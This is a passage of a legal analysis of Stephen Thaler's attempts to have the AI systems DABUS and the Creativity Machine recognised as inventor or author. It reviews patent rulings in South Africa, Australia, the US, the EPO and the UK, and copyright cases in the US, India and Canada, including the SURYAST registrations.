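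Legal title to the invention played a smaller part in this decision. Thaler had signed a document assigning the invention from DABUS to himself, signing both as the machine's legal representative and as the recipient. Bahr wrote in a footnote that Thaler's own concession that DABUS could own nothing cast doubt on the document, but he did not base the decision on this point.

Thaler's side also argued that the office had already granted patents on the DABUS machine, and so had implicitly approved the way it invents. Bahr answered that a patent for a camera does not allow the camera to hold a copyright. He also denied that the office was pushing Thaler to name a human who had not invented anything, since that would break the same statute. If Thaler's account of the facts was correct, then no one could lawfully be listed as the inventor.

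Ireland and Lohr point out in *‘DABUS’* that there had been little guidance on AI inventorship before the three refusals. They think the offices left open the more pressing question of how much a human has to contribute when an AI system does part of the work. Thaler's applications could not have answered it, because he said there was no human contribution.

### South Africa grants a patent

In 2019 Thaler combined both inventions in a single application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an applicant file once and then pursue the application country by country. On 28 July 2021 South Africa's patent office published its acceptance of the South African application. Patent 2021/03242 names Thaler as the owner and DABUS as the inventor, with a note that the invention was "autonomously generated by an artificial intelligence". IPWatchdog's *DABUS Gets Its First Patent in South Africa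 Under Formalities Examination* (2021) described the DABUS team as celebrating but cautioned that the grant might mean less than it would elsewhere.

South Africa's patent office did not examine whether inventions were new or inventive. It granted a patent if the paperwork was in order. The project replies that the paperwork includes the inventor's name, so the office did check the relevant point. That is right in principle, but Adams & Adams' *South African Patent Office's Recent Grant of a Patent for an Invention* (2021) explains why the check was so limited. Under the treaty's rules, if the international application already contains a declaration about the inventor's identity, an office may ask for evidence only if it has reasonable doubts. A 2009 directive from the South African registrar also waived proof of the applicant's entitlement if the same applicant had made the earlier filings.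 The firm concludes that Thaler's route left the office "virtually no room" to question either the inventor or the title.

Spoor & Fisher, another South African firm, thinks the office could have refused the application and was wrong to grant it. It reads the directive as removing the need for a new assignment, but still requiring some proof that the applicant got his rights from the inventor. Thaler's side had filed no such proof, and had struck out the words on the standard form that say the applicant acquired the right by assignment. The firm adds that the South African statute calls the inventor "him". The two firms disagree about who was at fault for the grant, but both expect it to be hard to defend in court.

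Thaldar and Naidoo (2021), in *AI inventorship*, argue that the grant was correct, "whether intentional or not". South African courts interpret statutes in light of their purpose, and Thaldar and Naidoo take the purpose of patents to be promoting innovation, whatever its source. They also dispute that an inventor must be able to hold rights. If a woman invents something and dies before anyone files, the application must still name her, although the dead have no legal personality, and her estate gets the patent. This example shows that an inventor need not be a legal person on the day of filing, but not that an inventor need never have been one. The woman had a right to her invention while she was alive, and her estate's claim derives from that right.

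The patent has almost no weight as precedent because the registrar gave no reasons that another office could follow, nobody argued against granting it, and no court has ruled on whether it is valid.

### Justice Beach and the word "inventor"

Two days after the South African publication, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia gave the first reasoned judgment in Thaler's favour. The Australian patent office had treated his application as lapsed because a regulation requires "the name of the inventor". Beach set that decision aside and sent the application back to the office, but did not grant a patent.

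Beach started with the word "inventor". The Australian Act does not define it, so it has its ordinary meaning, and he classed it as an agent noun, a noun for whatever performs the action of a verb. "Dishwasher" and "computer" can each mean a person or a machine, though "computer" once meant only a person who did calculations. The commissioner of patents pointed to dictionaries that define an inventor as "someone who invents". Beach replied that dictionaries record past usage, and that nobody would write a definition covering things that invent until such things existed.

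The argument that "inventor" is an agent noun assumes nothing about DABUS, and it shows only that the word can refer to a machine. "Voter" is also an agent noun, but a machine that marks ballot papers does not qualify for the electoral roll. Context determines which agents a statute covers, so Beach turned to the purpose of the Act.

The object clause of Australia's Patents Act refers to promoting "economic wellbeing through technological innovation" and spreading technology. The commissioner stressed the next sentence, about balancing the interests of producers, owners, users and the public. Justice Beach thought that the office's reading defeated the Act's object, since an invention could be new, useful and inventive but unpatentable because no human had made it. He noted that the test for obviousness does not depend on what the actual inventor was thinking. He also worried that the first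 human to notice a machine's result, perhaps an intern, might claim to be its inventor.

The argument is persuasive only if some inventions have no human inventor. Beach offered a survey of AI in drug research as evidence that such inventions exist, but most of his examples, such as software that predicts the shapes of proteins, are tools that scientists use in their own projects. When he discussed incentives, he quoted an article by Ryan Abbott, the law professor who had attended the British hearing on Thaler's side.

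On autonomy, he explicitly assumed that the system sets its own goals, chooses freely among ways of reaching them and finds its own data. He then asked whether anyone could seriously call such a system a mere tool. Perhaps no one could, but he never found that DABUS met this description. He thought DABUS, as Thaler described it, was only "semi-autonomous", and his own summary of its training includes the human approvals and the predetermined hot buttons.

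Finally, Beach considered whether Thaler had title to the invention. Australian law allows a patent to go to a person who "derives title to the invention from the inventor". The commissioner took this to mean that the inventor must first have had title. Beach gave "derives" its everyday sense of getting something from a source. Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in the program, controlled the machine, and obtained the unpublished invention from it. In Beach's view, DABUS never had to hold title, because Thaler's possession of the invention and his ownership and control of DABUS gave him title from the moment of creation, much as a farmer owns the crops his land and labour produce.

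The British Act has no equally loose phrase, which may explain part of the difference from Jones's decision. Even so, possessing an idea is an odd notion, because two people can have the same idea without either taking it from the other. Beach relied on old patent forms in which applicants declared that they were "in possession of" their invention. He held only that Thaler had title "prima facie", on the material so far, and acknowledged that in other cases the programmer, the trainer, the supplier of the data or the operator might have a claim. Thaler seemed to fill nearly all of these roles, so the court did not have to settle a dispute over ownership.

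Neither party had a reason to dispute the facts. The commissioner accepted that Thaler was not the inventor, and Beach said it was not necessary at this stage to consider whether the named entity had really invented anything. Both parties still agreed on appeal that the invention was the output of DABUS, according to *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), in which five judges of the Federal Court of Australia reversed Beach.

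## 2021 to 2026: higher courts hold that only a human can be an inventor

Between September 2021 and December 2023, appeal judges in Britain, Australia and the United States, and an appeal board at the European Patent Office, ruled that DABUS could not be an inventor. They were interpreting different laws and disagreed about what an applicant can do if he says no human made the invention.

### Australia: entitlement starts with a person

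In April 2022, five judges of the Federal Court of Australia reversed Justice Beach's decision. They began with the regulation that Thaler had failed to satisfy, which requires the inventor's name so that the applicant's entitlement to a patent is clear. They therefore gave "inventor" the meaning it has in the section of the Patents Act that lists who may receive a patent. Under that section, a patent may go to the inventor, someone entitled to have the patent assigned to them, someone who derives title from either of them, or the legal representative of any of these people if that person has died.

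Beach had treated the items as alternatives, so Thaler might qualify under a later one even though DABUS, which is not a person, failed the first. The appeal judges read the first item as covering a person who is the inventor, and the later items as covering people who get the entitlement from that person, directly or through others. They doubted that Parliament had used "inventor" in a different sense in the third item. DABUS has no legal identity and cannot assign anything, so Thaler could not get the entitlement from it.

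The judges also relied on a 1624 English statute that allowed monopolies for the "true and first inventor", and on later courts' descriptions of the patent as a reward for that person's ingenuity. This history supports their conclusion less firmly than they suggest, because the phrase once also covered people who merely brought an invention into the country from abroad. The judges explained this as a reward for a useful service when travel was dangerous. The law has therefore treated people who devised nothing as inventors, although all of them were human. The judges acknowledged that no earlier court had considered whether a machine could be an inventor.

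The appeal judges also criticised Beach's method. They thought he had treated a policy he considered desirable as the Act's purpose. They noted that most of his technical material, including his survey of AI in drug research and part of his description of DABUS, was never in evidence. Thaler's side replied that this was uncontroversial background. The commissioner had made his use of this material a separate ground of appeal, which the judges did not need to decide.

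The parties had agreed on only a few facts. DABUS was an AI system whose output was the alleged invention. Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in the source code, paid the running costs, and was not the inventor. The judges did not treat the last point as settled. They wrote that whether someone is an inventor is a question of law, and that whether this application had a human inventor "remains undecided". If anyone had raised the question, a court might have had to consider what weight to give to Thaler's ownership of the computer and code and his payment of the running costs. The judges did not say that these facts would be enough to make him the inventor, but they rejected Beach's premise that nobody could patent an invention devised by an AI system unless DABUS could be an inventor.

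On 11 November 2022, the High Court, Australia's top court, refused to hear a further appeal, according to a later note on the Federal Court judgment.

### The United States: what "individual" means

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit considered two patent applications, one for the beacon and one for the container. Judge Stark, writing for a three-judge panel, said the court needed only the definition in the Patent Act, which since 2011 has described an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something. He said the court did not need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems, which he called "metaphysical matters".

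The Act does not define "individual", but in 2012 the US Supreme Court, interpreting a different statute, held that the word ordinarily means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. Stark found further support in the Dictionary Act, which sets out how to read other federal laws. It provides that "person" and "whoever" normally include companies and other organisations "as well as individuals", which implies that individuals are something different.

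This is a firmer basis than the patent office had used in 2020, when it relied partly on the word "whoever". Thaler objected that the Act also uses "whoever" for those who infringe patents, and that companies can infringe. Stark answered that the ability to infringe a patent has no bearing on the ability to invent. On this reading, American patent law can hold non-human bodies liable for infringement without recognising them as inventors.

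Like the patent office, Stark relied on the words "himself or herself", and he noted that Congress did not add "itself". The pronouns alone would be weak evidence, since people drafting a law with humans in mind naturally use human pronouns, but they fit the definition. Inventors must also normally swear that they believe they are the original inventor. Stark said he was not deciding whether an AI system can form beliefs, but he observed that nothing in the record showed that one can, and that Thaler had made the required statements himself, supposedly on behalf of DABUS.

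Stark also cited the earlier rulings on companies and states, and said their reasoning did not depend on the fact that both are collective bodies. Thaler also cited a provision under which a patent cannot be refused because of how the invention was made. Stark read it as a rule about obviousness, which lets an invention qualify even if it came from routine testing, and thought it had no bearing on who the inventor is.

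The court did not examine how the beacon and the container came about. Thaler maintained that he had contributed nothing to their conception, and the patent office did not challenge this, so the judges had to decide the case on undisputed facts. They also left open whether people can patent inventions made with the help of AI, a question the USPTO has since addressed in its guidance.

### Europe: an application with no inventor

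The European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal, an internal tribunal, dismissed Thaler's two appeals on 21 December 2021. Its reasons in the container case, *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2021), and the beacon case, *Designation of inventor/DABUS II* (2021), are almost identical. The board had more difficulty with the second of Thaler's two requests.

His first request was to name DABUS as the inventor. The European Patent Convention does not define "inventor", so the board gave the word its ordinary meaning, as international law requires for treaties. It quoted two dictionaries that define an inventor as a person, the kind of evidence Beach had dismissed. Its better argument was that the convention initially gives the right to a European patent to the inventor, so the inventor has to be someone who can hold a right.

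The board used the phrase "a person with legal capacity". Read literally, this could include a company, but the board had framed the question as whether an applicant may name something other than a natural person as the inventor.

Thaler also argued that the public has a right to know how an invention was made. The board found no such right in the convention. Inventors can ask the office not to publish their names, which would make little sense if the rules existed to inform the public. An applicant who wants to acknowledge a machine can also describe its role in the text of the application. This considerably weakens the argument from honesty, at least in Europe, because Thaler could tell the truth about DABUS without naming it as the inventor, though it leaves open whom he should name instead.

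In his second request, a fallback, Thaler named no inventor. He stated that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously and that he had the right to the patent as the machine's owner and creator. The board accepted part of this argument, reasoning that the rules on naming exist to give inventors certain rights, so the duty to name one arguably does not apply where there is no human inventor.

But an applicant who is not the inventor must also state where his right to the patent comes from. Under the convention, he can be the inventor's employer or successor in title. A successor takes over a right that someone else already held. DABUS never held one, so Thaler could not be its successor, even though he owned the machine. National law might let him own its output in other ways, but the board held that such rules could not add to the convention's list of who is entitled to a European patent.

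The board recognised that this leaves a gap, because the convention does not make patentability depend on how an invention came about. A machine's invention could therefore be patentable in principle although nobody has the right to a patent on it. The board declined to fill the gap. It knew of no case law that would stop a machine's user or owner from naming himself as the inventor, which Thaler later tried, and of no unrelated application in which the problem had arisen. It thought that lawmakers should decide whether the problem was real.

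### Britain: an honest answer to a question about persons

Three months earlier, the English Court of Appeal had split over the same fallback in *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021). All three judges agreed that an inventor must be a person, but Lord Justice Birss thought that Thaler's applications should proceed.

Thaler's form had to identify the "person or persons" he believed to be the inventor and indicate how he derived his right to the patent. Birss reasoned that Thaler believed there was no such person and had honestly said so, and the only consequence was that the office had no name to print. Thaler had also said that he derived his right from owning DABUS. If he was wrong about that, someone with a better claim to the patent could challenge him.

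Birss based this on the history of the Act. Before 1977, a company filing for its employee's invention needed the inventor's written assent, and even an innocent mistake could put the patent at risk. In 1970 the Banks Committee, which had reviewed the patent system, reported that the office could not check such declarations. It recommended that applicants simply name whoever they believed was the inventor. Birss concluded that Parliament had adopted this approach, that the form exists to put information on a public register, and that the office should not judge the applicant's claim. Neither side had told the court about this history, and Birss remarked that the advocates had been "distracted by glamour".

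Lord Justice Arnold and Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing accepted much of the history but disagreed with Birss about Thaler's form. They thought the office may not investigate whether an applicant's factual claims are true, but can reject an answer that is defective on its face. Arnold called Thaler's answer "a legal impossibility", however sincerely Thaler believed it. Laing distinguished an applicant who does not know who the inventor was from one who asserts that it was not a person. She also pointed out that Birss wrote in one sentence that Thaler had identified the person he believed to be the inventor, and in the next that Thaler had identified nobody.

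The majority's argument was stronger on the wording, but Birss's was stronger on the consequences. He asked the office's barrister what would have happened if Thaler had falsely named himself as the inventor. The barrister replied that the patents would probably have stood, because it was hard to imagine who else would be entitled to challenge them. So the office can stop an applicant who discloses that a machine made the invention, but not one who conceals it. Arnold did not decide what should happen when an applicant lies, since nobody had accused Thaler of lying.

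### Calves, nectarines and a psalter

Thaler's claim to own what DABUS produced rested on accession, the rule that whoever owns a cow also owns its calf. The Court of Appeal examined this argument in more detail than any other court. Under the British Act, a "rule of law" can give someone other than the inventor, such as an employer, the first claim to an invention. Thaler argued accession was such a rule.

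Arnold went back to William Blackstone's 1766 account of English law, whose examples include growing vegetables, pregnant animals and embroidered cloth. In each example, one physical thing produces or becomes another. Arnold thought the rule made sense for such things because whoever has exclusive possession of a cow can generally keep exclusive possession of its calf. Ideas are different because any number of people can use the same container design at once, even if someone else has exclusive possession of the computer that produced it.

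He also relied on a long line of cases in which judges had refused to treat information as property. In one, a man entered a nectarine breeder's orchard, stole four twigs and grafted them to grow his own trees. The breeder won back the wood because the thief had misused a trade secret, the genetic information in the twigs, and not because the breeder owned that information.

Ryan Abbott, who argued this part of the appeal, admitted that he knew of no case that had applied accession to an intangible product. Birss suggested one during the hearing. According to legend, St Columba copied another man's psalter, and an Irish king ruled, "to every cow her calf, and accordingly to every book its copy". Arnold replied that the king had only drawn an analogy, and a poor one, since copyright in a text belongs to its author, whoever owns the parchment. Similarly, a woman who takes a photograph with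 her friend's camera may own the copyright, and the friend does not.

Birss did not think the court needed to decide the point, but he was less sure that Thaler had no claim. He imagined a burglar who breaks into Thaler's office, reads what DABUS has produced and patents it in his own name. Thaler could sue him for breach of confidence. Birss thought it would be strange if a court could find that the burglar had wronged Thaler but not that Thaler had a better claim to the patent. He saw no insurmountable barrier to recognising a new rule for this situation, since the lack of precedent probably meant only that the situation was new.

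The burglar example shows only that Thaler had a better claim than a thief, not that he had the right to exclude everyone else, which a patent provides. A secret also loses its protection when it becomes public, whereas patent protection starts from publication. The example therefore does not defeat Arnold's objection to accession, but Birss was right that rejecting accession does not rule out every other rule that might favour the machine's owner.

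### What the UK Supreme Court decided, and what it did not

The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys intervened in the final British appeal to support Birss's reasoning. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the appeal on three issues.

The first was the meaning of "inventor". Lord Kitchin gave "deviser", the key word in the Act's definition, its ordinary meaning of a person who devises something. The rest of the Act fitted this reading. For example, the rules on ownership disputes are based on the premise that all rights start with the inventor, and another provision protects inventors if someone leaks their secret before the filing date.

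Until he had decided whether a machine could be an inventor, Kitchin carefully wrote that DABUS had "created" or "generated" a "technical advance", and avoided "devised" and "invention". At the end of this part he wrote that DABUS "did not devise any relevant invention". This is a conclusion of law, because on his reading only a person can devise an invention. Out of context, it could be mistaken for a finding that the machine had come up with nothing, but the court was still assuming that DABUS had produced both designs on its own.

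The second issue was accession. Kitchin saw "no principled basis" for applying it to concepts for new devices and methods. He also objected that anyone other than the inventor must claim the patent through the inventor, and here there was no inventor to claim through. Even a very generous rule of accession would not solve that problem.

The third question was whether the office could treat the applications as withdrawn. Kitchin agreed that Parliament had deliberately set a low bar for the inventor statement, and that the office should not check whether "genuine and plausible" statements were correct. But Thaler was neither unsure who the inventor was nor mistaken about the facts. The office could accept everything he said as true and still see that he had identified no person as the inventor and had no right to a patent.

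The court declined to decide whether advances that machines make autonomously should be patentable, or whether lawmakers should extend the word "inventor" to machines. Kitchin acknowledged that rapid progress in AI might have made these questions more important since Thaler filed, but said they were questions of policy. The court also did not decide whether Thaler could have succeeded by claiming that he had invented the designs using DABUS as a tool.

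The judgment went further than it needed to when Kitchin wrote that "the invention", in the Act's rules on ownership, necessarily means one that a person devised. The European board had thought that a machine's output could be a patentable invention with nobody entitled to the patent. Birss had thought that such output could be an invention without an inventor, and that the applicant could still get the patent. Kitchin's reading makes both views harder to defend in Britain.

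### Japan, South Korea and other countries

Thaler pursued the same application in many other places. The table combines the four sets of rulings above with the status The Artificial Inventor Project published on 6 March 2026. For the other countries, the project's summary gives outcomes and case numbers but not reasons.

| Jurisdiction | Latest decision on DABUS as inventor, with the main ground where known | Status in March 2026 |
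|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Circuit, August 2022: an inventor is an "individual", meaning a human | Final; the Supreme Court declined an appeal in April 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court, December 2023: an inventor is a natural person, and owning the machine gives no right to a patent | Final |
| European Patent Office | Legal Board of Appeal, December 2021: a machine is not an inventor and has no right to pass on | Final |
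| Australia | Five judges of the Federal Court, April 2022: entitlement must start with a human inventor | Final; the High Court declined an appeal in November 2022 |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court, January 2025: application denied | Final |
| South Korea | Seoul High Court, May 2024, after a June 2023 ruling by the Seoul Administrative Court | Appeal pending |
| New Zealand | High Court, 2023 | Thaler has permission to appeal |
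| Canada | Commissioner of Patents: application rejected | Appeal pending |
| China | Patent office: application rejected; a case in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court dates from 2024 | Appeal pending |
| India | None | Awaiting initial examination |

The project also lists final refusals in Israel, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, where officials had first accepted the application. A refusal in Brazil was under appeal, and Singapore had not yet examined the application. Courts in Germany and Switzerland focused instead on whether an applicant can name a human who caused the invention.

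The many refusals are limited evidence about AI because they all concern one applicant, one machine and the same two designs. If Thaler's account of how DABUS works is wrong, it is wrong in every case, however many courts have accepted it for the sake of argument. Kitchin gave no weight to Thaler's poor record abroad because the British appeal depended on the wording of a British statute.

The list is better evidence about the law because the judges agreed that a machine does not qualify as an inventor, even though they were working from different texts. The American Act uses the word "individual", the British Act uses "actual deviser", and the European convention and the Australian Act leave "inventor" undefined.

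### Did the judges decide what machines can do?

These courts hardly considered what AI systems are capable of. People who think that AI systems can invent often make this point, and also argue that the courts deferred to legislatures. The European Patent Office board wrote that its case did not concern whether an AI system can develop an invention without human direction. In Britain, Laing acknowledged that the facts might show that a machine can devise an invention, but still ruled against Thaler.

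Most of the courts' reasons fall into two groups, neither of which depends on how capable a machine is. Some come from the wording of a statute, such as "individual" or "himself or herself", and a legislature could remove them by amending a few lines. Others come from the legal status of machines, which cannot own or assign an invention, so a legislature would also have to decide who gets the patent. The Federal Court of Australia listed some candidates: the owner of the computer, the developer of the software, the owner of the copyright in its code, and whoever supplied the data.

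Judges occasionally came closer to saying what machines are. The Australian judges wrote that patent law assumes an invention arises from the mind of a natural person, and that it rewards "human endeavour". They were describing the law's purpose as they saw it, and had no evidence before them about artificial minds. In the first British appeal, the High Court judge suggested that the idea of an "inventive step" implies a human mind. Birss rejected this because the test for an inventive step ignores what the real inventor was thinking, a reason Beach had also given. Arnold agreed that the argument gave no independent support.

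The first half of the reply, about deference, is less accurate. Beach and Birss had both proposed ways for Thaler's applications to proceed under the existing statutes, and the judges who disagreed rejected those proposals on the merits. Those judges left reform to legislatures but decided for themselves what the current law means.

The higher courts also commented on whether the law needed reform. The Federal Circuit called Thaler's arguments about encouraging innovation "speculative". The European board doubted that there was a real problem, since the owner of an AI system might name himself as the inventor. The Australian judges thought the matter needed attention "with some urgency", citing the agreed facts. Those facts included the statement that Thaler was not the inventor, which the judges had declined to treat as settled.

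## 2018 to 2026: an AI named as author in copyright law

Thaler also tested copyright law by asking the US Copyright Office to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with an AI system as the author and himself as the owner. The office refused, and two courts upheld the refusal. The second, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, held in March 2025 that a human being must be the original author of any work protected by the Copyright Act.

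### "Created autonomously by machine"

Thaler's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his later request to the US Supreme Court, dates his application to 3 November 2018, while the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) dates it to May 2019. On the form, Thaler named the Creativity Machine, the predecessor of DABUS, as the author and described the work as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine". A claimant who is not the author must explain how he got the rights, and Thaler cited "ownership of the machine", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register* (2022).

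The office refused to register the picture in August 2019 because no human had created it. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, each time confirming that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" and arguing that the office had no legal basis for requiring it. In February 2022 the office's Review Board accepted his description of how the picture was made and ruled only on whether the law requires human authorship.

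Thaler then sued. In the district court he argued that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI", which might have made him the author. According to the D.C. Circuit, this was the first time he had made the argument. The trial judge held in August 2023 that he had waived it, or lost the right to raise it, by not making it to the office. The judge wrote that, on the record Thaler himself had designed, the only question was whether copyright covers a work that a computer generates autonomously.

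No American court therefore considered what Thaler had put into the system, what he had told it to do, or whether he had chosen this picture from many. As in the patent cases, the courts assumed that the machine had worked independently, but this time it was Thaler who tried to avoid that assumption.

### Why the court read "author" as human

The Copyright Act does not define "author". Judge Millett, writing for all three appeal judges, looked at what the rest of the Act implies about authors. A copyright belongs to its author as soon as the work exists, so the author must be able to own property. The copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When the author dies, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren inherit the right to cancel certain transfers. An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document. The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality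 or domicile, and it defines a joint work by the authors' intention to merge their contributions. Wherever it mentions machines, it treats them as equipment that people own, maintain and repair.

Millett argued that the provisions as a whole fit humans but not machines, without claiming that any of these features is essential. An author need not have children, and in the nineteenth century American married women could be authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights. The overall fit is good evidence that Congress had humans in mind, but not that it meant to exclude everything else.

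Millett therefore also relied on history. In 1973 the Copyright Office's manual already required works to owe their origin to "a human agent". Congress used the word "author" again in the 1976 Act, and courts presume that Congress keeps the settled meaning of a term it reuses. She also quoted CONTU's "inert instrument" passage as evidence of what people thought in 1976, although it came out two years after the Act.

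The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) suggests that CONTU's view of computers may no longer be accurate. Even if so, this barely weakens Millett's reasoning, because later computers can't change what a word meant in 1976. Her reasoning is easier to challenge where she wrote, in discussing joint works, "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." Nobody had offered evidence on this, and in Thaler's patent case the Federal Circuit had avoided a similar question about beliefs. But Millett did not treat intention as essential to authorship, so her conclusion doesn't depend on this claim.

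The Copyright Office also argued that the Constitution itself allows copyright only for human authors. The judges did not address this argument because the Act was enough to decide the case. Congress may therefore still be able to extend copyright to machine-made works by amending the Act, which it could not have done if the judges had accepted the argument.

### If a company can be an author

Thaler's best argument was that the Act already allows non-human authors. Under the Act, an employer "is considered the author" of its staff's work, known as "work made for hire". Companies and governments have been authors on this basis for over a century. They have no widows or grandchildren, so the provisions about an author's surviving family can't show that every author is human.

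Millett replied that the important word is "considered". A human employee creates the work, and the law instantly transfers the author's rights to the employer. If Congress had thought employers really were authors, she reasoned, it would have written that they "are" the author.

Judge Millett's argument relies heavily on the word "considered", but a law under which someone "is considered the author" for all its purposes arguably makes them the author. The structure of the Act supports her better. When Congress wanted companies to have an author's rights, it wrote a special rule for them, with a fixed term of 95 or 120 years instead of one based on the author's lifetime. It wrote no such rule for machines. Thaler also pointed out that a company registering a work need not disclose any human's part in it, but this shows only that the Copyright Office doesn't ask for that information.

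Thaler tried to use the same provision, treating the Creativity Machine as his employee. The Review Board answered that he had no contract with the machine, and the district judge said that the machine had no copyright to transfer. The D.C. Circuit reasoned more broadly that the Act protects only "original works of authorship", so if authorship means human authorship, that limit also applies to works made for hire. The provision decides who gets the rights in something a human made, so it does not remove the need for a human author.

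On appeal, Thaler argued again that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. His opening brief addressed the waiver in one sentence, which attributed the trial judge's ruling to "a misunderstanding of the record below". The judges held that this was not enough to preserve the argument. Thaler maintains that he told the office from the start that he was the machine's user and programmer. But by his own account, he offered those facts as reasons he should own the copyright, while agreeing that the picture had no traditional human author. Claiming to own a copyright is different from claiming to be the author, so the waiver ruling seems fair, though it left undecided the most useful question in the case, whether building and using the machine made him the author.

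Millett stressed that people can still copyright work they make with AI. The author must be the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI system, not the machine. She did not decide how much that person has to contribute, a question the Copyright Office had covered in a report two months earlier.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

After the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case, Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2025. The law professor Lawrence Lessig and other academics filed a brief in his support (Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2025).

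In his petition, Thaler compared AI with photography. He argued that courts protect lucky photographs, and that if he took pictures at random all day he would be the author of every one. He also cited a 1951 appeal ruling in which the judge imagined a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder. If the copyist likes the result, he can adopt the variation as his own and copyright it. Thaler's point was that someone who uses an AI system should not need more control over the outcome than a photographer or copyist does.

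The question is fair, but the copyist and the photographer are people who claim the work as theirs. Their example supports the argument Thaler had waived, that he was the author. It doesn't support his claim that the author was the machine he had named on the form. He also told the justices that his case was ideal because it contained "no factual disputes" about how much a human had contributed, but a court that took the comparison with photography seriously would need facts about that contribution.

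As a fallback, he relied on accession, as he had in the patent cases, and added examples of intangible things that go to the owner of what produced them, such as interest on a bank deposit. These examples partly answer the British judges' objection that the rule covers only physical things. However, accession could at most settle who owns the copyright in a picture, and the American courts had held that this picture had no copyright.

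The government chose not to respond, but the Supreme Court then asked it to, according to a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice (2025). The Court refused to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*), so the D.C. Circuit's holding stands. It binds only federal judges in Washington, but the federal appeals court in Chicago had already held in 2011 that authors must be human, and the Ninth Circuit had strongly implied the same in the macaque case.

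### India looks at what Thaler did

In May 2022, Thaler applied to register the same picture in India, this time naming DABUS as the author. Indian law has a rule much like Britain's section 9(3): if a computer generated the work, its author is whoever "causes the work to be created".

In 2023 the Indian copyright office asked Thaler to name a person as author in his application, and he declined. The office scheduled a hearing for March 2024, but his lawyers asked for a short delay and it never set a new date, according to Mondaq. Thaler went to the Delhi High Court, which gave the office eight weeks to decide, as Mishra (2026) reported in *HC sets deadline for copyright office to register AI artwork*.

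Unnat Pandit, India's Registrar of Copyrights, asked whether DABUS had designed itself, written its own code and chosen its own training, and if not, who had. No American court had reached these questions. Thaler's side explained that he had built and configured the system, taken the photographs that went into it, selected the thesaurus entries and English sentences, and written short descriptions linking words to images. DABUS then produced the picture without a text prompt.

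In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), dated 31 August, Pandit held that DABUS could not be the picture's author because the law does not recognise it as a person. He also concluded that Thaler could be the author because he had caused the picture to be created, writing that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work."

Pandit still relied on Thaler's own untested account but drew the opposite conclusion. He held that owning or designing a system does not make someone the author of everything it produces, and that the person's acts must be connected to the particular work. His reasoning is weak on that second requirement. The photographs and word lists seem to have been training material, which would connect Thaler to every picture DABUS made afterwards, so only his starting the process looks specific to this picture.

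The order also suggests a way around the objection that the British provision covers nothing. Pandit assessed originality from the picture itself. He accepted it as original because it was not shown to be a copy and its arrangement of forms and colours was more than mechanical. He then used the statute to identify the author. A British judge could not simply do the same under the European test of originality.

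Pandit invited Thaler to list himself as the author. Thaler would agree only if the register also credited DABUS as the generator, so Pandit rejected the application but left him free to pursue the claim with corrected details. Thaler could probably register the picture in India under his own name alone, but he has so far insisted on crediting DABUS.

### SURYAST and the registers that listed an AI

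Two official registers list an AI system as an author. Both entries are for *SURYAST*, an image credited to an app called RAGHAV and to Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi. Sahni gave the app his own photograph of a sunset, Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style to imitate, and a number setting how strongly to apply that style. He has called his applications "legal test cases". An Ankit Sahni was also among Thaler's lawyers in the Indian case, according to Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*.

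Sahni first tried to register a different image in India with the AI app RAGHAV as the only author, and the office refused. In November 2020 it registered *SURYAST* with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors, according to Managing IP's *India recognises AI as co-author of copyrighted artwork*. The office later sent Sahni a notice of withdrawal and asked about RAGHAV's legal status, which suggests that nobody had settled that question before registering the work. Sahni replied that the registrar had no power to withdraw a registration and would have to ask a high court, according to Managing IP's *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author*. The registration was still publicly listed when Canadian lawyers described it to a court in Canada, but it would be hard to defend after Pandit's ruling on DABUS.

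Sahni's Canadian registration, from December 2021, is even weaker evidence. Canada's intellectual property office issues certificates through an automated system and does not check who created the work. Applicants pay $63 and may not send in a copy, the Canadian copyright lawyer Howard Knopf explains in *Fair Dealing Week 2026* (HPK, 2026). In a lawsuit, the certificate counts as some evidence of copyright and ownership, but the other side can rebut it. The US Copyright Office, which does examine applications, refused to register *SURYAST*.

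In July 2024 a Canadian legal clinic, CIPPIC, asked the Federal Court of Canada to cancel the registration or at least remove RAGHAV from it. The clinic argues that only humans can be authors and that choosing two pictures and a number took too little skill and judgment to make Sahni an author. Sahni answers that both he and the app contributed, and that Canadian law already accepts companies as the "makers" of films. His better argument is that he took the photograph with a particular artistic aim, but that would show at most that Sahni himself is an author.

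The court may never decide that question. Under Canadian law, only the registrar or an "interested person" can ask it to correct the register, and Knopf, who once acted for the clinic in another case, doubts that the clinic qualifies. Nobody is accused of copying *SURYAST*, and Sahni has accepted the clinic's account of the facts. The clinic replies that no private party has a reason to challenge the entry, so a false entry would stay on the register unless a public interest group could object.

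In June 2026 the court allowed Music Publishers Canada (2026) to intervene in the case. In its arguments, filed on 15 July, the group agreed that only a human can be an author but asked the court to judge AI-assisted works case by case. The court had not ruled by then.

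## 2022 to 2026: how much human control US copyright requires

Thaler told the US Copyright Office that no human had made his picture, so the office did not have to decide in his case how much a human must contribute. Other applicants said they had contributed to their works. The office registered some of what they claimed, refused the rest, and published its reasons at length in January 2025. Jason Allen, an artist whose claim it refused, has asked a federal court in Colorado to overrule the office.

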